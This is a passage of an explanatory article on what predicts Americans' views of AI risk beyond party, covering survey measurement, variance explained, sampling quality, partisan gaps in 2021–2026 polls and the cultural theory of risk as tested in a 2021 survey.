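# Ideological and psychological predictors of AI risk views beyond party

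## What AI risk surveys measure and how a predictor is tested

AI risk views are how much people worry about artificial intelligence (AI), how they weigh its risks against its benefits, and what harm they expect from it. In the United States, where most research on these views comes from, pollsters usually break their results down by party, age and sex. A smaller body of work examines values, such as a belief in free markets, as well as trust in institutions, religious belief and personality. Any of these traits may be a predictor, meaning that it helps a researcher guess how a person will answer another question, whether or not it causes the answer.

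In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the young field of public opinion research on AI for the Centre for the Governance of AI, using a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. They found few agreed ways of measuring any given construct, an abstract quality such as trust that researchers can measure only by asking specific questions. Two studies can therefore both report on "concern about AI" while measuring different things.

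### The outcomes that surveys run together

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) and earlier surveys in the same series include a widely cited measure of general worry. Pew, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The question measures a person's overall feeling about AI, but not what they fear or how likely they think it is.

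Other researchers ask people to weigh risk against benefit. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) used a seven-point scale from "risks definitely outweigh the benefits" to the reverse. Such a scale combines two judgements, so a person who sees great danger and great promise chooses the same midpoint as a person who sees little of either. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by asking for the two ratings separately. In that survey, 57% of Americans rated the risks as high, 25% rated the benefits as high, and 15% did both.

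Support for using AI is another separate measure, because it depends on the task. A person can be pessimistic about AI in general and still support using it in a laboratory. In the same survey, 74% wanted AI to have at least a small role in forecasting the weather, while 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God.

Support for regulation is the outcome that writers most often mistake for worry. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures the two separately, with one seven-point question on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and another on whether it requires regulation. The answers can differ widely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, but 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that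 slowed development. At least 33% therefore backed the standards without expecting more harm than good. With so few opponents, there is also little variation in support for a predictor to explain. People can also want rules without trusting those who would write them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

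In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, which is fair, but the question doesn't ask how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who expects it within the decade might both reasonably answer "very concerned", so a study of who expects catastrophe needs a question about likelihood.

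Answers also depend on whether a question asks about society or about the respondent. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a May 2023 survey that found a much wider gap over jobs in the UK, where 64% of adults believed that robotics and AI would destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14% worried about their own current job.

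The choice of outcome can reverse a finding about who is concerned, such as whether concern about AI rises or falls with age. When Pew asked a general question about AI in June 2025, 56% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, against 47% of adults under 30, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). Pew also asked the same sample how concerned they were that AI would worsen the ability to do things on one's own, and 57% of adults under 30 were extremely or very concerned, against 46% of the oldest group.

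"Not sure" answers can produce a similar effect. In February 2026 data from Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact*, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. But 21% of the older group were unsure, compared with 8% of the younger group, so part of the gap reflects older people's reluctance to make a forecast.

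### How worried Americans are

On Pew's general question about AI, the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
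| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise happened between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew worded the 2021 question differently, with a short definition and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the jump came after the wording changed, so the change cannot explain it. Since 2023, changes in the total have been about the size of the survey's margin of error, which was 1.8 percentage points in 2026.

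A predictor can change while the national total stays flat. By McClain and Park's figures, 42% of adults under 30 and 61% of those 65 and over were more concerned than excited in 2023, a gap of 19 points. By 2026 the figures were 55% and 59%, though the national figure had stayed the same. Age had been a good predictor of general worry and within three years had nearly stopped being one, which is why findings about predictors need a date.

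The percentages also depend on which answers a survey offers. Roser, writing for the data publication Our World in Data, compared five differently worded American surveys from 2026. In Pew's survey, 37% chose a middle answer and only 9% gave a positive one. Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so that overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

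### Party, left-right identity and positions on issues

Political predictors need as much care as outcomes. Party questions measure attachment to a party. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 28% of adults considered themselves Republicans and 27% Democrats, and most of the rest chose "independent" or "something else". Pew then asked those people which party they leaned towards, and 18% of all adults leaned Republican and 22% Democratic. Pew's typical comparisons group leaners with the party they lean towards, so nearly half of the "Democrats" in them did not at first call themselves Democrats.

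Left-right identity is where people place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, or from left to right. It overlaps with party, but some Democrats are conservative, and some people with firm ideological views dislike both parties. Neither party nor left-right identity measures what a person thinks about policy, and policy views come in at least two kinds. Economic positions concern taxes, redistribution and the regulation of business. Social positions concern personal freedom, order, tradition and religion. A libertarian who wants low taxes and legal drugs is on the right economically and on the left socially, and may choose the middle of a left-right scale. If economic and social conservatism pushed opinion about AI in opposite directions, a left-right scale could show no relationship with worry even though both affected it. Despite its name, the British "libertarian-authoritarian"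 scale measures only social values, so a person's score on it does not show what they think of free markets.

### How researchers put a number on a predictor

The simplest measure is the correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a person's trust in technology companies doesn't help predict their worry with a straight-line rule. At −1, each one-point increase in trust goes with the same drop in worry. Correlations between attitudes in surveys are usually well short of −1 or 1.

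A correlation ignores everything else about the person. Suppose that trusting people are also younger, and that the young worry less. Some of the correlation between trust and worry would then belong to age. Researchers deal with this by regression, which fits an equation such as:

worry = *a* + *b*₁ × trust + *b*₂ × age + *b*₃ × education + error

The coefficient *b*₁ is the average difference in worry between two people who are one step apart on the trust scale but alike in age and education, the controls. A step on a five-point scale is not equivalent to a step on a ten-point scale, so many researchers report standardised coefficients, which express both trust and worry in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. A standardised coefficient of −0.2 means that a person one standard deviation more trusting than another is, on average,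 0.2 standard deviations less worried.

Adding controls can hide part of a trait's effect. If free-market beliefs make people trust companies, and that trust makes them calmer about AI, then controlling for trust will shrink the coefficient on free-market beliefs, even though those beliefs caused the trust. Two studies with different controls can therefore report different coefficients for the same trait without contradicting each other.

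Variance explained, or R², is the share of the differences between people in an outcome that all the predictors in an equation together account for, from 0 to 1. With a single predictor, it equals the correlation squared, so a small correlation gives a much smaller R². If 55% of one group are worried and 45% of another group of the same size are, the correlation between group and worry is 0.1 and the R² is 0.01, which means group membership accounts for one percent of the differences between people. Even a 30-point gap gives an R² of only 0.09. By the same arithmetic, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in Pew's June 2026 survey, 56% against 49%, gives an R² of about half of one percent.

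A statistically significant result can still be small. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In a simple random sample of 5,000 people, a correlation of 0.03 meets that standard but is almost useless for predicting anyone's opinion.

Poor questions limit all of these numbers because careless or ambiguous answers add noise that no predictor can explain. Researchers therefore combine several questions into a scale. Palm and colleagues asked about AI's future effects on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. They reported an alpha of 0.92, where values closer to 1 mean that answers to the different questions correlate more strongly.

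Researchers use latent class analysis to find groups of people whose answers follow similar patterns, rather than starting with a trait and testing how well it predicts worry. The researcher picks a number of groups, and a computer program estimates the size of each group, how likely its members are to give each answer, and each respondent's probability of belonging to it. The researcher repeats this with more and fewer groups, keeps the version that best balances fit against simplicity, and only then tests whether age, party or values predict membership. The method could identify people like the 15% who rated both risks and benefits as high, whom an average would place in the middle. Its main weakness is that the groups are easy to misinterpret, because the researcher names them and a label like "optimists" can make a group seem more distinct than it is in the data.

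### Why a predictor is not yet a cause

Suppose a survey finds that people who distrust technology companies worry more about AI. Distrust may have made them worried, or they may have become worried first, perhaps after a bad experience with a chatbot, and then come to distrust the companies that make such products. A third factor, such as losing a job, may also have caused both. Researchers can control for a third factor, but only if they measured it. Controls can't show whether distrust or worry came first, because the survey measured both at the same time.

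A survey experiment can test whether reading a text changes people's answers. The researcher randomly assigns respondents to groups, gives each group a different text, and compares their answers afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text. Asking questions before the reading as well makes the estimate more precise. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of wording that describes AI systems as if they were people, compared participants' answers before and after they read a packet of text. The questions covered subjects including the loss of human control and the replacement of workers. For some subjects, the second round used different questions so that participants would not simply repeat their earlier answers.

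Experimenters cannot assign people a religion, a personality or a lifelong belief in free markets. Experiments on such traits instead use something related, such as a reminder of the trait or an argument that appeals to it, and measure the effect of that.

A panel study, in which researchers question the same people more than once, helps show which attitude came first. If people who distrusted companies in 2024 grew more worried by 2026 than people who trusted companies and were equally worried in 2024, the distrust came before the increase in worry. This is better evidence than a single survey provides, though an unmeasured third factor could still have caused both. Pew's yearly figures come from a standing pool of respondents called a panel, but they aren't this kind of evidence, because the percentages alone don't show whether the worried young adults of 2026 are the same people who were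 calm in 2024.

### Who answers the questions

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew builds its panel by mailing invitations to home addresses drawn at random from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to join. In an opt-in sample, people sign themselves up, usually for small payments. Opt-in samples are cheap, and most of the research uses them. Among the 112 studies that Dreksler, Law and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, 39% used other samples with some adjustment to resemble the population, and 43% recruited online with no adjustment.

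Opt-in polls can give very different results from panels like Pew's on rare or extreme opinions. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which one in five young adults in the United States called the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the question to its own panel and got 3%. Some opt-in respondents click through without reading, and others are bots. Pew calculates that a fraudster with five AI bot accounts, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day at a dollar per survey, could in principle earn $30,000 a month. Pew's own panelists have one account each and answer fewer than two surveys a month on average. How often such fraud happens is less certain. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reasonably points out that an AI agent's ability to pass a survey's checks does not show that such agents are present in the samples in large numbers.

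Bad respondents distort correlations as well as percentages. Random clicking weakens real correlations, while yea-saying, the habit of agreeing with any statement, can create false ones. Someone who agrees with everything will agree both that secret groups run the world and that AI threatens humanity, and enough such people will make the two beliefs look correlated when they are not. Pew Research Center (2026) checked for yea-saying, among other faults, in an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults. Studies that rely on agree-or-disagree questions in opt-in samples are the most exposed to this problem, unless they include some statements with the opposite meaning.

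Probability panels have their own weakness, which is that many people decline to join or later drop out. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 88% of the panelists contacted responded, but the cumulative response rate, which counts those refusals and dropouts, was 3%. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that the method is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of sample, and disclose this. The low response rate gives their objection some support, because pollsters can weight a sample to match the population on education or past vote, but not on traits for which they have no population figures, and people who dislike new technology may be less willing to join a mostly online panel. However, Langer Research Associates (2026), a polling firm, quotes a study by Pape and Price that found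 far less inattentive answering and smaller question-wording effects in probability panels. Probability panels remain the better guide to the share of the public that holds a view, but an opt-in study can still be informative about the link between a trait and a view, especially when a second study with a different kind of sample finds the same link.

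## How much party and left-right identity predict

When Pew first asked Americans about AI in daily life, in 2021, Republicans were more worried than Democrats, but by 2026 Democrats were more worried. The gap in 2026 was 7 points on Pew's general question and more than 20 points on some questions from other pollsters. Even the widest of these gaps accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers.

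### Pew's party figures since 2021

Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, traced concern in each party up to June 2025. Among Democrats, 31% were more concerned than excited in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, the figure was 59% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. The national total of 37% in 2021 implies that the Republican figure that year was in the mid-forties, so it was more than 10 points higher than the Democratic figure in both 2021 and 2023.

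The parties nearly matched in 2025, mostly because Republicans had become less worried. Their figure fell by 9 points in two years, while the Democratic figure rose by 5. By June 2026 a gap had opened, with Democrats at 56% and Republicans at 49%, almost entirely because the Democratic figure had risen. With roughly 1,600 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points, so the 2026 gap is probably real and the one-point difference in 2025 is too small to interpret.

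These figures compare groups whose membership changes. A worried Republican who stops identifying with the party lowers the Republican figure, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. This may explain some of the change since 2023.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. That share rose by 13 points among liberals, 11 among independents and 10 among Democrats. It must have risen much less among Republicans for the total to have risen by only 7.

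All of these figures are American, and the United States is not typical. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in Pew's 2025 global survey, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 42% felt both equally, while half of Americans were more concerned. A country's overall level of worry doesn't show whether its left or its right worries more. The more worried party in the United States changed within five years, so the current American pattern may not hold in Britain or Canada.

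### Conservatives and AI in 2021

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, offered a psychological explanation for the earlier pattern, in which the right worried more. They argued that conservatives are more sensitive to threat and uncertainty, so they see more risk in AI and are less willing to rely on it. The participants in all five of their studies had signed up online to do paid surveys.

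In Castelo and Ward's first study, 400 Americans read a short description of what AI could do and why some people feared it. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how risky it was to rely on AI to diagnose disease, to drive cars and in general, and how comfortable they would be doing so. Socially conservative people were less comfortable with all three, with standardised coefficients of −0.13 for medicine, −0.19 for cars and −0.15 for AI in general, after controlling for age, gender, income and education. They also saw more risk in medical AI (0.14) and driverless cars (0.22). For AI in general, the coefficient for risk was 0.08 and not statistically significant.

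Conservatism by itself explained only 1% of the variance in comfort with medical AI, 2% for AI in general and 4% for driverless cars. Gender mattered at least as much, as women rated their comfort about 10 points lower than men did on the 100-point scale.

Castelo and Ward suspected that conservatives were reacting to high stakes, and tested this in their next two studies. In one, 417 people rated how far they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from diagnosing disease to evaluating jokes. Conservatism predicted lower trust only for the tasks that a separate group had judged consequential, with a tiny coefficient of −0.04. This result was highly significant, but the analysis used all 27 ratings from each person, and one person's ratings tend to be similar, which can make a result look more certain than it is. In the other study, which is better evidence, Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people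 to think about either a driverless car or a music recommender. More conservative participants saw more risk in the car (0.27) but not in the music recommender (0.04).

In the last two studies, arguments that appealed to conservative moral values failed to increase conservatives' support for AI in healthcare. In the fourth, conservatives' support was about the same after an argument about reducing disease and infection as after one about fair access to care, while liberals' support was lower after the disease argument (7.07) than after the fair access argument (7.90). In the fifth, 200 self-described conservatives read either an argument about purity, tradition and patriotism or one about fairness and care, and average support was almost identical, at 6.23 and 6.26 respectively.

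Castelo and Ward acknowledge that their results on conservatism and risk are only correlations. Their findings fit Pew's 2021 figures, but later polls show a partial reversal. YouGov (2026) found in February that Republicans were more likely than Democrats or independents to trust AI. A month later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found no real difference in trust in AI-generated information, with 19% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats trusting it most or almost all of the time. The comparison with polls is also imperfect because some Republicans are not social conservatives, and someone who would refuse to ride in a driverless car may still be relaxed about AI's effect on the country.

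### The wider gaps of 2026

As late as October 2025, Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers when asked directly about AI's risk to society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin-Madison, found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky. The age gap was much larger, with 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 and 44.1% of those 65 and over giving those answers.

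In a Quinnipiac University Poll five months later, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said they were "very concerned" about AI. That 21-point gap was larger than the gaps between men and women (12 points), between any two generations (at most 8 points), and between college graduates and other adults (1 point).

Two polls from September 2026 found party gaps of similar size. In a poll from the AP-NORC Center, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, 2026, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*).

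The gap is unlikely to be a quirk of one kind of sample, because the three pollsters find respondents in different ways. Quinnipiac phones randomly generated numbers, AP-NORC uses a probability panel, and YouGov surveys people who have signed up online. The gap also doesn't look like a sign of unfamiliarity with AI, since Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that Democrats use AI at work slightly more often than Republicans.

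Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans in both polls that reported them separately. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 42% of independents were very concerned, and in YouGov's September poll, 45% called the risks very serious. When Fox News (2026) polled registered voters in April, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats viewed AI unfavourably. The party gap may reflect unusually low concern among Republicans more than unusually high concern among Democrats.

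### What a 22-point gap is worth

A difference of 76% against 54% looks large, but party is still a weak guide to what an individual thinks. Suppose that a sample contains equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Then 65% of the whole sample says "too fast". For a yes-or-no answer, the variance is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who don't:

total variance = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275

Each party's figure is 0.11 away from the average, so the variance that party accounts for is:

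0.11² = 0.0121

Dividing the second number by the first gives the variance explained, and its square root is the correlation:

R² = 0.0121 / 0.2275 ≈ 0.05

*r* ≈ 0.23

Party explains about 5% of the variance, and the other 95% is variation among people in the same party. Knowing someone's party also does little to help predict their answer. Majorities of both parties said "too fast", so that is the best guess for everyone, and it is right 65% of the time whether or not party is known. On YouGov's question about very serious risks, knowing party raises the share of correct guesses from 59% to 62%. Real samples also include people who belong to neither party, and their answers usually fall between those of the two parties, so the true R² is probably a bit lower than this calculation suggests.

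### Why the gap depends on the question

Pew found a 7-point gap only three months after Quinnipiac found a 21-point gap. Much of the difference is probably due to how the two organisations ask their questions and count the answers.

The party gap in Quinnipiac's poll depends on which answers count as concern. It is 21 points for "very concerned" alone, but 11 points (89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans) if "somewhat concerned" also counts, because half of Republicans chose that milder answer, compared with 40% of Democrats. So most people in both parties are concerned, and the parties differ more in how strongly they feel. A difference remains when the four answers are scored from 1 for "not concerned at all" to 4 for "very concerned". Democrats then average about 3.3 and Republicans about 3.0, and party explains about 4% of the variance.

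Pew's question doesn't measure strength of feeling, so someone terrified of AI and someone mildly uneasy can both choose "more concerned than excited". Pew also counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while Quinnipiac and YouGov report independents separately, so the people they count as Democrats and Republicans are more committed to their party.

Even a small change in a question's subject can change the partisan gap. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 58% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans said AI was developing faster than people had expected. The gap was three times as wide when AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing *too* fast. Democrats and Republicans seem to agree fairly well on how fast AI is moving but disagree more on whether that is bad.

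### The companies that make AI

Republicans and Democrats have also come to view some companies differently. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of America's most visible brands, OpenAI's 2024 score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios (2026), and it had also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Gottfried and colleagues found that the parties also diverged in their confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly, after barely differing in 2024.

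Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the exception, with a gap of only 1 point. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. One company is limited evidence, but the contrast suggests that Republicans have not warmed to every AI company. However, the survey measured reputation, and people who admire a company may still fear its product.

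Opinions of AI itself changed less evenly. In the same survey, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. So did 35% of Democrats, even though Democrats as a whole were growing more worried during that period.

### Where sorting is weak and where it is visible

Sorting is political scientists' term for how closely opinion on an issue lines up with party or left-right identity. On AI, sorting is now visible in how strongly people worry and whether they want development to slow down, but it remains weak on whether they are concerned at all and what they expect for their own careers. The table applies the calculation above, with two equal-sized groups, to each main question.

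| Survey and answer | Democrats | Republicans | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, 2023: more concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | 1.7% |
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025: more concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025: very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | under 0.1% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026: very concerned | 49% | 28% | 4.7% |
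| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026: very or somewhat concerned | 89% | 78% | 2.2% |
| Axios, May 2026: AI will harm own career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% | 0.7% |
| Pew, June 2026: more concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 0.5% |
| YouGov, September 2026: risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 6.0% |
| Labow, September 2026: AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 5.3% |

The 8-point party gap on careers and wages is about the same as the gap between Gen Z (42% expected harm) and millennials (33%).

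Party is also a weak predictor of some of the goals people set for the government. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held each view, and that they also agreed about promoting innovation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of Americans considered it important to establish guardrails for AI. If the public were split evenly between two parties, the largest possible gap on that question would be 18 points, and that would require everyone who disagreed to belong to the same party.

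The parties divide when a question touches on something they already disagree about. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The environmental gap may have little to do with AI itself. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports on a 2025 poll by an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. The party gap on AI's environmental impact was 13 points, the smallest for any industry in the poll.

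Democrats and Republicans also differ more when a question involves government spending. Eom and colleagues found that the two parties saw almost equal risk in AI, but 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research. For industry funding, the figures were 57% and 53%.

Many people don't see AI as an issue that belongs to either party. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Fox News found in April that 51% of voters preferred the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, which left almost nobody undecided, and that 84% of Republicans chose their own party. People may choose their own party out of loyalty when pollsters press them to pick one.

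The clearest political disagreement over AI in the autumn of 2026 was about what to give up for safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September poll for *Politico* in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether the United States should slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Donald Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead. A voter can therefore take the danger seriously and still oppose a slowdown, for fear that China would reach powerful AI first.

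## Individualism, egalitarianism and other cultural worldviews

Most disagreement about AI is between people of the same party, so researchers have looked at other differences, such as cultural worldview, a person's general preference about how society should be ordered. Social scientists have used worldviews since the 1980s to explain why people disagree about nuclear power, pollution and guns. In the main test on AI, from 2021, worldviews and related attitudes considerably improved predictions of people's opinions. But egalitarians, who tend to be wary of new technologies, were more favourable to AI than other people.

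### Grid, group and the choice of dangers

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the cultural theory of risk in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that people judge a danger partly by how acknowledging it would affect the kind of society they want. Calling an activity dangerous invites restrictions on it and blame for those who engage in it. People therefore tend to see danger in activities that offend their idea of a good society, and to overlook it in activities that such a society depends on.

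Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes the two dimensions that Douglas combined to classify ways of life into four types. "Group" is how far people depend on one another and act together. "Grid" is how far rank, sex, age or office determines what a person may do.

| Way of life | Group | Grid | View of society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Low | Low | People should compete freely and look after themselves |
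| Egalitarian | High | Low | People should act together as equals |
| Hierarchical | High | High | Everyone should have a set place under recognised authorities |
| Fatalist | Low | High | Other people and luck decide most things |

Douglas and Wildavsky's main example was environmental risk. Individualists play it down because accepting it would justify restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists also play it down, because a warning about pollution implies that the people in charge have failed. Egalitarians readily believe industry is harmful because they already see it as a source of unjust inequality.

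Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold beliefs that suit their way of life because those beliefs help to keep it going. Many social scientists distrust this kind of explanation, since a way of life has no mind and cannot make anyone believe anything. Kahan, a law professor at Yale, offers a psychological explanation instead, which he calls cultural cognition. In his account, people get status and self-respect from groups that share their values, and they risk losing both if they disagree with the group about a contested danger. Without noticing, they drift towards the beliefs common among people like them.

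Kahan also changed how researchers measure worldviews. Earlier questionnaires had a separate scale for each way of life. Many people scored high on the scales for rival ways of life, so it was unclear what the theory predicted about them. Kahan and his collaborators used two scales instead. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, the view that society should take responsibility for its members' needs. Respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives".

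In a survey of 1,800 Americans, Kahan's team used these scales to explain why white men see less environmental risk than other people. The difference came almost entirely from white men with hierarchical views. Kahan argues that these men have the most status to lose if people come to see industry as dangerous.

An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, is more relevant to AI because few people had an opinion about it beforehand. About 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Kahan's team gave some participants balanced information about its risks and benefits and gave others none. Without the information, people with opposite worldviews held similar opinions, and about 61% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read the same information, an estimated 86% of hierarchical individualists thought so, compared with 23%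 of egalitarian communitarians, based on the study's statistical model.

### What the theory predicts for AI

The environmental example applies fairly easily to AI. Individualists should doubt AI's dangers, because accepting them would justify regulating business. Egalitarians should believe in them, because a few rich companies build the most powerful systems and could use them to widen inequality. In the doctoral dissertation *Artificial Intelligence Aversion in Public Policy*, Livingston (2024) made these predictions and added that hierarchists would be relatively relaxed, since AI could help the authorities keep order. Livingston expected fatalists to be among the most averse to AI, but also thought that they might be resigned to it.

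The opposite predictions are also easy to defend. An egalitarian might prefer a machine's decision to a prejudiced manager's, and an individualist might fear that governments will use AI to watch people. The theory gives a firm prediction only when combined with a claim about what AI means to each group. Kahan accepts that such meanings depend on history, and argues that the theory need not predict what people will fight about. His position is reasonable for comparing countries or centuries, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a researcher can explain any unexpected result by proposing a different meaning.

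### The 2021 test

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults online in May 2021, with quotas for age, gender, race and region. They also surveyed 425 computing students, a sample too small for their main analysis.

Before mentioning AI, the survey measured four values with four statements each. The statements on individualism and egalitarianism came from Kahan's scales. The other two values were general risk aversion, which concerns everyday life, and techno-skepticism, or discomfort with new technology. Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, its "careful management" and its regulation by government. They answered first about AI in general and then about three of six applications, which included medical diagnosis,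 predictive policing and autonomous weapons. The survey had no questions about how worried people were or whether they expected a catastrophe, so the results measure support for AI more than fear of it.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of regressions that a computer fits together. The model treats egalitarianism as a trait that nobody can observe directly and that the four answers reflect imperfectly. It also allows one attitude to influence another. In simplified form, the equations are:

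benefit = *a* × values + *c* × background + error

support = *b* × benefit + *d* × values + *e* × background + error

Here "background" includes age, education, income and position on a liberal-conservative scale. A value can affect support directly (*d*) or by changing how much benefit a person sees in AI (*ab*), so its total effect is *d* + *ab*.

To find out how much the values mattered, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues refitted the model with every path from the values to the five outcomes set to zero. Both versions included demographics and left-right identity, so the drop in variance explained (R²) is roughly what the values added beyond those variables.

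| Outcome | R² with values | R² without values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| AI will benefit society | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Support for using AI | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Support for careful management | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Support for government regulation | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Removing the values cut the variance explained by more than half for regulation but made almost no difference for use. Values are still relevant to whether people want AI used, because they influence perceived benefit, as the first two rows show. Perceived benefit stayed in the equation for use and provides most of its predictive power. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues advise caution about the figures for use because the model fitted that outcome less well than the others.

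Party explains at most 6% of the variance in the 2026 polls, but comparing that figure with the drop of 12 percentage points overstates how much worldviews explain. The drop reflects all four values together, and only individualism and egalitarianism are worldviews in Douglas and Wildavsky's sense. Techno-skepticism is already an opinion about technology, so one would expect it to help predict opinions about AI. The model also corrects for measurement error, which raises R² above what a simple comparison of survey answers would give.

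### Why egalitarians liked AI more

More individualistic people were more supportive of using AI, and more techno-skeptical people were less supportive, as earlier research on technology would suggest. More egalitarian and more risk-averse people were also more supportive, although both traits are usually associated with skepticism about new technologies.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may see automated systems as a way to weaken unfair hierarchies. A computer that screens job applications, for example, is not part of an old boys' network. This is plausible for 2021, when the public knew little about biased algorithms, but the study did not ask people whether they saw AI this way. The explanation also fits poorly with the finding that egalitarian members of the public were more supportive of autonomous weapons, which do nothing obvious to make society more equal.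 The researchers attribute that support instead to the survey's remark that such weapons would put fewer service members in danger. Among the computing students, who were more likely to know the arguments against these weapons, egalitarians were less supportive of them.

The result could also come from the choice of control variables. One of the techno-skepticism statements is that new technologies are more about profit than about improving lives, a typical egalitarian complaint. Holding techno-skepticism constant removes some of the reasons an egalitarian might have for disliking AI. The comparison is then between people who are equally suspicious of technology, and the more egalitarian of them could well be more favourable to AI. The same may be true of risk aversion. A cautious person with no particular dislike of technology might welcome earlier diagnoses or safer cars, both of which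 the survey mentioned.

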